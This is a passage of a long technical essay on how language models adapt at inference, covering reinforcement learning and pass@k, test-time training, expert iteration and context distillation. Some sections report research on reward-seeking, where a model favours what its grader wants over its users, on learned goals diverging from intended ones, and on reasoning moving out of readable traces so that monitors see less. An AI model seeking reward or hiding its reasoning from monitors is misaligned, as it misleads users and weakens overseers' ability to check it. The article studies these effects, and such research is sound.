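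I would therefore call the account an analogy, though it can still suggest experiments. For instance, Liu and colleagues compare the number of training traces per question to the number of examples per task in meta-learning, and the length of a trace to the number of inner steps. To establish a mechanism, researchers would need to find a quantity inside a real reasoning model that each step reduces, and show that the steps follow its gradient.

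### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning trains the inner procedure, it might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only make it more reliable at finding solutions it already found occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at k = 128. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

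Such a crossing can occur with only two problems. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 95% but lowers it on the hard one to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But by k = 4 the base model is slightly ahead, and at k = 100 its average pass@k is 93%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

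A simplified equation for the training explains how this can happen. If π(τ) is the probability of a response τ, r(τ) its reward, r̄ the average reward and η a step size, then

$$\Delta\pi(\tau)=\eta\,\pi(\tau)\,\big(r(\tau)-\bar r\big)$$

Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe competing variants in a population. A response that the model never produces has π = 0, so its probability cannot grow. Rare correct responses gain probability slowly and can disappear as common ones become dominant.

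In a real network, though, the same weights produce every response. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a fuller version in which a reward for one response also changes the probability of others, including responses to different prompts. Training on many problems can therefore raise the probability of a solution the model never sampled during training. This is the main way reinforcement learning could extend what a model can do.

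*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many times it tried. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some maths benchmarks, where the base model was already strong, pass@k barely improved or fell. In a separate reply, Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a base model sometimes reaches a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead at large k.

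Training on a stronger model's traces gives the learner material it might never produce itself. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a seven-billion-weight model reached a pass@8 of 36.7% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on a reasoning model's traces, 20.3% after fine-tuning on traces from a weaker source, and 27.4% after reinforcement learning on its own attempts. On a harder benchmark, reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than either kind of fine-tuning.

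The weight changes look simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the rank-1 part of the update, which has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction, recovers more than 99% of the performance gain. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that part can be described with only 8,192 numbers. Such a small change would be natural if training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. But a small change could also connect existing skills in a new way, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute.

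Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an "ability". A model that samples from all its tokens gives almost every possible text at least some tiny probability, including the correct solution. If the solution's probability is one in a million, a thousand attempts will find it about 0.1% of the time, so the model will almost always fail a test at k = 1,000. Raising that probability to a half is amplification in the strict sense, but anyone using the model would call it a new ability. Yue and colleagues showed that the training runs they examined mostly did not produce such increases. Their models date from 2025, and their result does not establish a limit on what longer or more varied training can do.

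### Reasoning without written steps

A model can also do more of the work in its activations, before it writes anything. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that base models that predicted text better after pretraining, as measured by perplexity, later reasoned better without written steps. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

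draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and its later ability without written reasoning. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its activations through the same layers several times and so computes for longer without producing text.

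Better pretraining in the outer loop lets a model skip writing out steps that a weaker model has to write out. Some of the inner loop's adaptation then takes place in the activations, so the written trace is an incomplete record of it. This matters in practice to developers who read the traces to check what a model is doing. Wang, Low and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their traces, though they call both of their measures imperfect.

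### What the learned procedure aims at

In MAML, the researcher specifies the loss that the inner loop reduces. In RL² and in reasoning models, the researcher specifies only the outer reward, and the network may learn any procedure that earned that reward during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed the consequences in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a learned system a mesa-optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. That objective is the mesa-objective, and the one the outer loop rewarded is the base objective.

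The goal a network learns can differ from the intended one and still produce the same results on every training task. Suppose that in all the training mazes, the exit was the only red object. A network that plans routes to the exit and one that plans routes to red things would earn the same reward, so the outer loop would not favour either. In a maze with a blue exit and a red cupboard, the second network would plan just as skilfully, but its route would lead to the cupboard. Retaining the ability to plan while pursuing the wrong goal is potentially worse than a general failure.

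A reasoning trace that proposes several plans, compares them and picks one contains search. It is less clear whether this makes the model a mesa-optimiser, because the definition also requires the model to represent an objective internally, and the written trace may not reveal that objective. Many learned procedures may instead be collections of heuristics with no single goal.

Without settling this, one can ask which traits training makes more common. Let z be 1 for responses that show a trait, such as reasoning about how the grader will mark the answer, and 0 for the rest. The simplified equation above then gives

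$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)$$

This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if it correlates with higher reward, even if the reward function doesn't measure it. If half of all responses show the trait and earn 0.7 on average, while the others earn 0.5, the covariance is 0.05. If no response shows it, the covariance is zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduced both effects in a small artificial system. A trait with no influence on the reward increased when it correlated positively with the quality of the actions, decreased when it correlated negatively, and did not change when no action displayed it.

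Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward itself. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking the dominant strategy even when its starting probability is very low.

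The effect comes from how often training reinforces each strategy. Suppose each reinforcement multiplies a strategy's strength by 1.01, and a general strategy starts 10,000 times weaker than the local tricks that each suit a single environment. After 1,000 reinforcements in one environment, the general strategy and the local trick have both grown about 21,000-fold, so the general strategy is still 10,000 times weaker. If the same 1,000 reinforcements are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only ten and grows by about 10%, while the general strategy gets all 1,000 and ends up about twice as strong as any local trick. This assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others.

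The same variety makes the inner loop useful. Raventós and colleagues' networks could handle new regression rules only after training on many, and the Adaptive Agent needed a vast range of tasks. The general strategy that training favours may be careful problem-solving, working out what the grader will reward, or a mixture of the two. The reward does not distinguish between them as long as both earn it.

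*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in real training. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a run that had no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say whether the amount of reinforcement learning, its variety or something particular to o3 explains the different results.

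## Updating weights during inference

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights with gradient steps during inference, whereas reading a prompt and writing out reasoning leave them all fixed. In dynamic evaluation, its oldest form in language modelling, the model predicts the next stretch of a document, takes a gradient step on its errors, and continues with the updated weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which dynamic evaluation cut Transformer-XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.3 to 16.4.

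### A model whose only memory is its weights

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* explains the method using a transformer with no attention layers, which predicts each token from the current token alone. If a novel has a character named Ilse Varga, the model must predict the surname from "Ilse" alone each time, however often the full name has already appeared.

Gradient steps give this model a memory. Let W₀ be its weights at the start of the text and xₜ the t-th token. The model predicts xₜ from xₜ₋₁, compares its prediction with the actual token, and updates its weights:

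$$\ell_t(W)=-\log p_W(x_t\mid x_{t-1}),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

After the first "Ilse Varga", the weights give "Varga" a higher probability after "Ilse", and this lasts until later steps overwrite it.

How well this works depends on how W₀ came about. There are two natural losses for training it:

$$L_{\text{naive}}(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_0),\qquad L_{\text{E2E}}(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

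The naive loss scores every prediction with the starting weights, as if they would stay fixed during inference. Most work on dynamic evaluation has started from weights trained this way. The end-to-end loss includes the inference-time updates in training and scores each prediction with the weights the model would have at that point in the text. Its gradient must pass back through the updates, as in MAML.

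On sequences of 128 tokens, updating naively trained weights during inference worked only slightly better than leaving them fixed. When the weights were trained with the end-to-end loss, the same architecture and update rule came close to the performance of a transformer with full attention. This method is called TTT-E2E.

### From the toy model to long documents

Taking one step per token is slow, because each step has to wait for the one before, and a gradient from a single token is noisy. TTT-E2E therefore averages the gradient over a mini-batch of about 1,000 tokens, so a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 gradient steps. But the weights don't change within a batch, so the toy model, which has no attention, can't use earlier tokens from the same batch. The full method restores attention over a sliding window of the most recent 8,000 tokens. The window has to be at least as long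 as a mini-batch so that attention covers the tokens not yet used to update the weights.

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each token separately. TTT-E2E updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. It freezes the attention layers because updating them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Each block with an updated MLP layer also has a second, fixed MLP layer to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Updating more layers lets the model store more. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep pace with full attention as the context grew. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve gave no further improvement.

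The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention, by about the same margin. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs with fixed-size memory, did worse by comparison as the context grew. Full attention also needs more compute per token as the context grows. TTT-E2E uses a constant amount, and at 128,000 tokens it processed the input 2.7 times faster than full attention.

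TTT-E2E already has a lower loss than full attention over the first 1,000 tokens, before its first gradient step, so part of its lead does not come from remembering the text. At that stage, both do the same computation with different weights. The team suggests that fixed weights must suit every position in a long context, while weights that will change later only need to suit the current text. In the earlier MAML example, preparing a weight to adapt made it worse before it adapted. The end-to-end loss discourages that tradeoff because it also counts predictions made before the first update.

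A low average loss is also weak evidence that a model can recall details. In a pass-key test, the model has to repeat a random number placed somewhere in a long, irrelevant text. The scores below are the fraction of correct answers.

| Context (tokens) | Share inside the window | Sliding window, no updates | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
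| 32,000 | 25% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

TTT-E2E's scores track the share of the text still inside the attention window. The model finds the number when it is in that window and almost never otherwise, so the weight updates contributed nothing to this task. A random number that appears once has almost no effect on the average next-token loss, so minimizing that loss did little to make either loop preserve it.

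Training is also slow on shorter sequences. At 8,000 tokens, a typical length for pretraining, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention, although at 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster. One cause is that the standard fast software for attention cannot compute gradients of gradients. The team proposes starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer and using TTT-E2E only for the last part of training, but has not tested this.

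### Linear attention as gradient descent

Some attention layers already amount to test-time training. Suppose a layer's memory is a matrix W, and each token supplies a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The layer should learn to return the value when it receives the key, so let the inner loss be ½‖Wkₜ − vₜ‖². Its gradient with respect to W is (Wkₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ, and one step of size β gives

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\beta\,(W_{t-1}k_t-v_t)\,k_t^{\top}=W_{t-1}\big(I-\beta k_tk_t^{\top}\big)+\beta v_tk_t^{\top}$$

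This is the update rule of DeltaNet, a type of linear attention. Now start from W₀ = 0 and compute every gradient at W₀ instead of at the current W. The prediction W₀kₜ is always zero, so each step just adds βvₜkₜᵀ. When a query q arrives, the memory returns

$$W_Tq=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\,(k_t\cdot q)$$

which is ordinary linear attention, and the same sum that von Oswald and colleagues used to show gradient descent inside a forward pass.

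The two rules differ when a key appears twice. Suppose a key of length 1 is paired first with the value 3 and later with 5, and β is 1. Linear attention adds the values and returns 8. DeltaNet stores 3, computes an error of 2 when the key recurs, corrects it and returns 5. Gated DeltaNet adds learned gates that control how quickly old contents fade.

Calling W an activation or a weight doesn't change what the network computes. The network computes W from the input and discards it with the context, as with an activation, but later tokens pass through W and gradient steps change it, as with a weight. Hinton and Plaut's fast weights were similarly between the two.

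The choice of inner loss matters. In models with 760 million weights, replacing a separate key-value loss in each layer with one next-token loss at the end of the network reduced the test loss from 2.819 to 2.806. Without updates, the same models had a test loss of 2.827. This change led to TTT-E2E, which can also be viewed as a recurrent network whose memory is a set of MLP weights.

### Gradient steps without preparation

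Saka measured how gradient steps at inference affect models that were not trained to use them. The procedure reads a document in chunks of 128 tokens, with attention limited to the last 2,000 tokens. After scoring each chunk, it takes one gradient step on the output matrices of the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. It resets the weights for each new document. The table shows how much this reduced the next-token loss on books, with the best step size for each model.

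| Model | Attention | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 0.8% |

The hybrid models use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four blocks. By the derivation above, those blocks already take something like a gradient step at every token, and Saka concludes that a further step adds little. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are different model series and may differ in more than their attention. Two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text and use softmax attention, also improved. The loss they were trained to minimize fell by 8% and 20% on books.

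The softmax models seem to have learned mostly a book's vocabulary and style. Their loss was already lower in the first tenth of a book, and the gap widened towards the end. Updating the last quarter of the blocks worked best, updating the middle worked almost as well, and updating the first quarter slightly increased the loss. Taking four smaller steps per chunk worked less well than taking one.

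A longer attention window did not give the same benefit. Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats per token with 2,000 tokens of context and 3.091 with 32,000, while gradient steps with the 2,000-token window lowered it to 2.922. However, the 30,000 extra tokens helped surprisingly little, and a model that used long contexts well would be a stronger baseline.

Saka tested retrieval under three conditions. The model received the whole document, only the last 2,000 tokens, or the last 2,000 tokens after its weights had updated on the whole document. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks that includes finding hidden items, Qwen3-4B scored 81% at 16,000 tokens with the whole document, 18% with only the last 2,000 tokens, and 18% with those tokens and the weight updates. On BABILong, which hides simple facts in other text, the scores were 39%, 11% and 12%, respectively.

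On every task where the window reduced accuracy, accuracy with the updates was within about two points of accuracy with the plain window. The updates seemed to recover 5 points on a set of 60 questions, but the difference shrank to 1.3 points with 149 questions. Qwen3.8-27B gave the same result, though it had little to gain from the updates because it is a hybrid model.

### Writing a fact or a behaviour into the weights

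Training a model repeatedly on a fact can teach it to reproduce the original wording without teaching it to answer rephrased questions reliably. Saka trained Qwen3-4B on single invented facts. One gradient step had no effect. After 20 passes over a fact, the model always completed the original wording correctly, but it answered a rephrased question correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

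Recall also depended on the format of the question. Qwen3.8-27B learned 100 facts as plain questions and answers, and recalled 78% of them when Saka rephrased the questions but kept that format. In the chat format that users normally see, it recalled 30%, compared with 80% when the prompt included the fact.

Storing 30 facts one after another also damaged other abilities. Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of this drop occurred because the model failed to mark its final answer in the expected way. With a more lenient scorer, its score fell from 86% to 72%.

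Saka's alternative, distillation, trains on the model's own behaviour. The model first found a hidden rule about triples of whole numbers by asking yes-or-no questions. It then judged new triples with the rule in its prompt, and training adjusted an adapter until the model made the same judgements without the rule. Scores are the probability that the model ranks a random triple that obeys the rule above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Over 100 games, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 after distillation and 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. A hybrid model scored 0.88 in both conditions. Training on the sentence stating the rule left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, although it could recite the sentence perfectly.

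One such behavioural write changed the GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points. Saka attributes the difference to the training objective, since this write moved the weights more than the fact writes did. But the mathematics comparison is between 30 facts in a 4-billion-weight model and one rule in an 8-billion-weight model. Distillation also used many worked judgements, while the text method used a single sentence. The result resembles that of Lampinen and colleagues, who improved fine-tuning by having a model first draw out the consequences of its documents.

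Distillation can teach only what the model can already do with the prompt. On a legal multiple-choice test, Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% without examples and 66.5% with a few in its prompt. Distilling its own judgements gave 65.5%, while training on 1,024 correct answers gave 77.5%.

### Can training make the updates retrieve?

Saka says that retrieval gains have been reported for models trained to use their updates, including TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT. This is correct for In-Place TTT, but the pass-key results contradict it for TTT-E2E.

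*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo et al., 2026) updates the output matrices of existing MLP layers and leaves attention unchanged. The inner loss is the negative inner product of the layer's output and a target, which gives a purely additive update like that of linear attention. The target comes from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. When the text contains "Ilse Varga", the update can therefore link the activations at "Ilse" to "Varga", making "Varga" more likely the next time "Ilse" appears.

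Qwen3-4B received about 35 billion tokens of further training, with and without this mechanism. At a context length of 64,000 tokens, the model scored 78.7% on RULER with updates and 74.3% without. At 128,000, the scores were 77.0% and 74.8%, while at 4,000 the updates lowered the score by half a point. Both versions kept full attention, so the gains were in addition to what attention already provided.

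Feng and colleagues tested the recovery of lost text more directly, using 4-billion-weight models they trained from scratch. At 8,000 tokens, a model with sliding-window attention scored 9.9% on RULER, while one with full attention scored 38.1%. Weight updates during inference raised the sliding-window score to 26.8%, closing about 60% of the gap.

The benefit was much smaller on more realistic questions. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied In-Place TTT to LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Accuracy rose from 33.4% to 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 27.2% to 25.4% for Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was diluting the memory. When they used the benchmark's annotations to take larger update steps on the passages that contained the answer, Llama's accuracy rose to 37.8%. Taking larger steps on irrelevant passages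 instead lowered it to 29.6%.

Select-TTT estimates relevance without annotations. It measures how strongly the model's internal state at each passage predicts the words of the question, and scales the weight update accordingly. This gave 37.4% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. However, the model has to know the question before it reads the text, so the resulting memory may be less useful for a different question later.

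*PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) cuts a long text into short segments. Its inner loop trains an adapter on all of them as one batch, using next-token loss. The outer loss then measures how well the adapted model answers questions about the text. To save memory, the outer loop differentiates through only the last few inner steps.

A Qwen model with half a billion weights did better on BABILong with PERK than when it was fine-tuned to answer from its prompt. PERK's average advantage on texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens was 10 points for questions that needed one fact and 41 points for questions that needed three. At 128,000 tokens, PERK answered 61.4% of the one-fact questions correctly and the prompted model answered none correctly, though this length was four times the prompted model's original context window.

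At 64,000 tokens, PERK took 11.4 seconds and 19.6 GB of memory, compared with 32.6 seconds and 55.7 GB for the long prompt. The prompt needed less time and memory for short texts. It was also more accurate when the relevant passage was always at the beginning, or always at the end, in both training and testing. PERK was far less sensitive to changes in the passage's position, probably because it processes the segments as a batch.

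Gradient steps can store retrievable facts, but next-token training does not reliably produce this ability. PERK's outer loop directly rewards recall, and In-Place TTT's inner rule stores associations between neighbouring tokens. Storing associations is not enough, since Gated DeltaNet also does this but scored only 0.07 on the 128,000-token pass-key test.

### Training on one problem

The same method can adapt a model to a single puzzle. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues generated altered versions of each puzzle's examples and trained a model on them before it answered. If the rule is to fill in closed shapes, for example, mirror images of the examples follow it too, so three examples can become many. *Test time training enhances in-context learning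 of nonlinear functions* (Kuwataka and Suzuki, 2025) cites a sixfold improvement in accuracy. The improvement was that large partly because the language models of the time did so poorly on these puzzles without this extra training.

A hard mathematics problem comes with no solved examples to train on, so an AI system has to make its own. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, prompted a language model to write easier variants of a problem and ran reinforcement learning on them before returning to the original. It reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

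Kaya and Rui (2026), in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, trained a model to write better practice problems. In their method, MASS, Llama 3.1 8B writes practice problems with solutions for each target problem, takes gradient steps on them, and then attempts the target. In the outer loop, a second, smaller model learns to weight the practice problems, and the main model gets a reward for writing problems that improve its answer to the target after it trains on them.

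On the MATH-500 benchmark, the original model solved 43.6% of the problems. Training on randomly chosen mathematics problems before each attempt lowered this to 41.2%, and training on practice problems that the original model wrote raised it to 46.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 49.1%, and MASS reached 59.0%.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the gradient steps at inference. The outer loop also trained the model to solve problems, and Kaya and Rui do not report how the trained model did without the updates. They call their baselines compute-matched but give no compute figures. Writing six practice problems may take about as much compute as several more attempts at the target, so a vote over those attempts would be a useful comparison.

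*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* gives fuller compute comparisons. Its method, TTT-Consolidate, trains an adapter on eight attempts at a problem together, made by various models. The adapted model then writes a new solution with only the question in its prompt. In the table, every method uses about 1.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per problem, including the compute for the attempts. The scores are Qwen3-1.7B's averages over ten mathematics and science benchmarks.

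| Method | At most 3 of 8 attempts correct | No attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 attempts, by a model that scores solutions | 24.5% | 0% |
| Best of 10 attempts, by a model that scores reasoning steps | 29.1% | 0% |
| Repeatedly combining attempts in the prompt | 17.9% | 5.4% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 35.4% | 23.6% |

A majority vote over 18 attempts scored 22.6% in the first setting, using 1.5 times the compute. The method again needed preparation by the outer loop. On the 2026 AIME contest, when none of the attempts was correct, it scored 26.7%, but only 5.0% when the adapter started from untrained values. The method also relied mostly on the reasoning in the attempts. In a separate test that changed the final answers so that the majority was wrong but left the reasoning alone, TTT-Consolidate lost 5 to 17 points, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to combine attempts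 in its prompt lost up to 64 points.

These comparisons favour TTT-Consolidate in one respect, because the team deliberately chose sets in which most or all of the attempts had failed, and no method that selects among wrong answers can do well on those. Letting Qwen3-1.7B reason for up to 16,000 tokens gave an average of 28.5%, more than TTT-Consolidate achieved from eight wrong attempts. A trace of that length takes roughly 9 × 10¹³ FLOP on a model this size, less than a tenth of the budget in the table. A vote over ten such traces would have been a stronger baseline than any in the table.

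Excluding the attempts themselves, TTT-Consolidate took 25 seconds of elapsed time per problem, including 2 seconds for the gradient steps, while the most accurate method that reads all the attempts in the prompt took 55 seconds. TTT-Consolidate's peak memory was about 6 GB higher because training has to store gradients.

### When gradient steps add to context

If a model already makes the ideal Bayesian prediction from its context, gradient steps on that context cannot improve the prediction on average, because they use the same information. They can therefore help only if the model falls short of this ideal or the task comes from a different distribution than the training tasks.

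Real models can benefit from updating their weights during inference. TTT-E2E reduced the loss by 0.018 even when attention covered the whole 8,000-token context and the text resembled the training data.

When the distribution changes to a fair coin, the two-coin predictor does not settle on 0.5, so its average loss is about 0.92 nats per flip, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.5. Adding more flips to the context does not close this gap, but gradient steps on those flips can change the weights, and therefore which biases the model treats as possible.

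Kuwataka and Suzuki prove a result of this kind for a simple transformer with one attention layer. Each task has the form y = σ(β·x) plus noise, where the direction β and the curve σ change from task to task. During pretraining, the attention layer learns which directions are likely. Reading examples then helps the model find β, but doesn't change the layer that represents the curve.

The test-time procedure has three stages. The first takes a gradient step on the pretrained model's own output to find a rough direction, which requires fewer examples than starting from the labels. The second refines the direction with further steps on the true labels, and the third fits the output layer to the new curve. With enough examples and a wide enough network, the prediction error approaches the noise level. The final prediction uses only the updated weights, because softmax attention over the examples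 would add a bias that never disappears. Earlier theory offered no such guarantee for in-context learning alone, but that does not prove that in-context learning fails.

In Kuwataka and Suzuki's experiment with a two-layer GPT-2, in-context learning did better than this theory suggests. When the test curves came from the training distribution, the model adapted to each new curve from its examples alone, and gradient steps made little difference. They then varied a component of the curve that had stayed the same size throughout training. Gradient steps now gave clearly lower errors than in-context learning, and the errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

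Saka found that training on very few examples of a familiar kind of task gave no benefit. Training Qwen3.8-27B on four legal questions with their answers changed its accuracy on new questions from 73% to 72%. Qwen3-4B stayed at 58%.

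## Turning temporary adaptation into lasting weights

Most of the adaptation described so far disappears after use. Consolidation moves its results into lasting weights, usually in a cycle. A slow, compute-intensive inference procedure produces answers, and the model is trained to give those answers with less computation. The better model then improves the next round of slow inference.

### Expert iteration

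Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this cycle expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves in a single pass. A tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations before choosing. Each round has four steps:

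1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records what share of its simulations began with each move.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to those shares.
4. The new apprentice guides the search towards promising moves, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

DeepMind's AlphaZero adds a prediction of who will win. In Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network outputs a probability pₐ for each move a and a value v for the position. A search of 800 simulations converts these into better move probabilities πₐ, and the finished game supplies a result z of 1, 0 or −1. The loss is

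$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third penalises large weights.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search runs 200, 560 and 40 simulations on them. The targets are then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is 1.09 before training and would be 0.75 if the network matched the targets exactly. After training, the next search of a similar position starts with the second move rated most probable, so it can use its simulations to look further ahead. The rules are the only outside information in the cycle, and they already determine the value of every move.

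In Hex, Anthony and colleagues first trained an apprentice network on an ordinary search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided search beat the ordinary one in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but an ordinary search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

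The expert limits how good the apprentice can become in one round. Progress depends on how far the search improves on the network and how much of that improvement the network can learn. Further rounds raise the limit, and later apprentices in the Hex experiment beat earlier experts.

A network may still perform far worse alone than with search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. This difference is an amortisation gap, with the search as the reference. The network alone was still rated close to AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion using 176 GPUs for its search.

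The cycle takes a lot of computation because each training example needs its own search. AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, to generate games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to train on them. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program.

### Language models trained on their own solutions

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar cycle to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. The researchers gave the model a few worked examples, and it wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next set.

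This loop stalls when the remaining questions are all too hard, because failed attempts add no training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question and asked it to write reasoning that led to that answer. They removed this hint before training, so the examples looked as if the model had solved the questions unaided.

The final model, GPT-J trained with STaR, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly scored 60.0%, and a model 30 times larger fine-tuned the same way scored 73.0%. But the filter checks only the final answer, so with five choices per question, a random guess with meaningless reasoning would pass a fifth of the time.

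AlphaZero's trained network can choose a move without searching, but a model trained with STaR still writes out its reasoning. STaR makes good reasoning more likely on the first attempt, so the model needs fewer attempts.

Reinforcement learning for today's reasoning models follows the same cycle, but the model makes more attempts per problem and training makes failed responses less likely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and concluded that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Without a reliable check, a model may train on its own confident mistakes or give less varied answers. Most of the papers were only months old, so the survey is more reliable as a record of what researchers are trying than as a guide to which methods will last.

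### Context distillation

The expensive procedure can also be reading a long prompt. If a company puts the same 2,000-token manual before every request, context distillation can train the model to behave as if the manual were there. The teacher is the original model with the prompt, and the student is a copy without it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

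$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here c is the prompt, x a question, y an answer, θ the original weights and θ_c the student's weights. The KL divergence is zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher.

The prompted model therefore sets the limit on what distillation can achieve. If it misreads a clause in the manual, perfect distillation copies the misreading. Repeating the process with the same prompt does not raise the limit, as another round of expert iteration can, because the prompted model provides no new information. Saka's rule-finding experiment came close to this limit.

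A student trained on one question can learn to answer it without learning the rest of the document, so developers usually have a language model generate many questions. The teacher then has to answer each question, the student has to train on each answer, and developers have to repeat the process for every new document.

### Producing the update in one pass

Charakorn and colleagues amortised context distillation with a hypernetwork, Doc-to-LoRA, which takes the frozen language model's activations on a document and outputs a LoRA adapter. They trained it on the distillation objective across a large collection of documents, so it learns to produce adapters that work for questions it has not seen. It processes long documents in chunks, and each chunk adds to the adapter's rank.

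The table compares it with ordinary distillation on 100 samples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Each score is a percentage of the model's score when the passage is in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Seconds per update |
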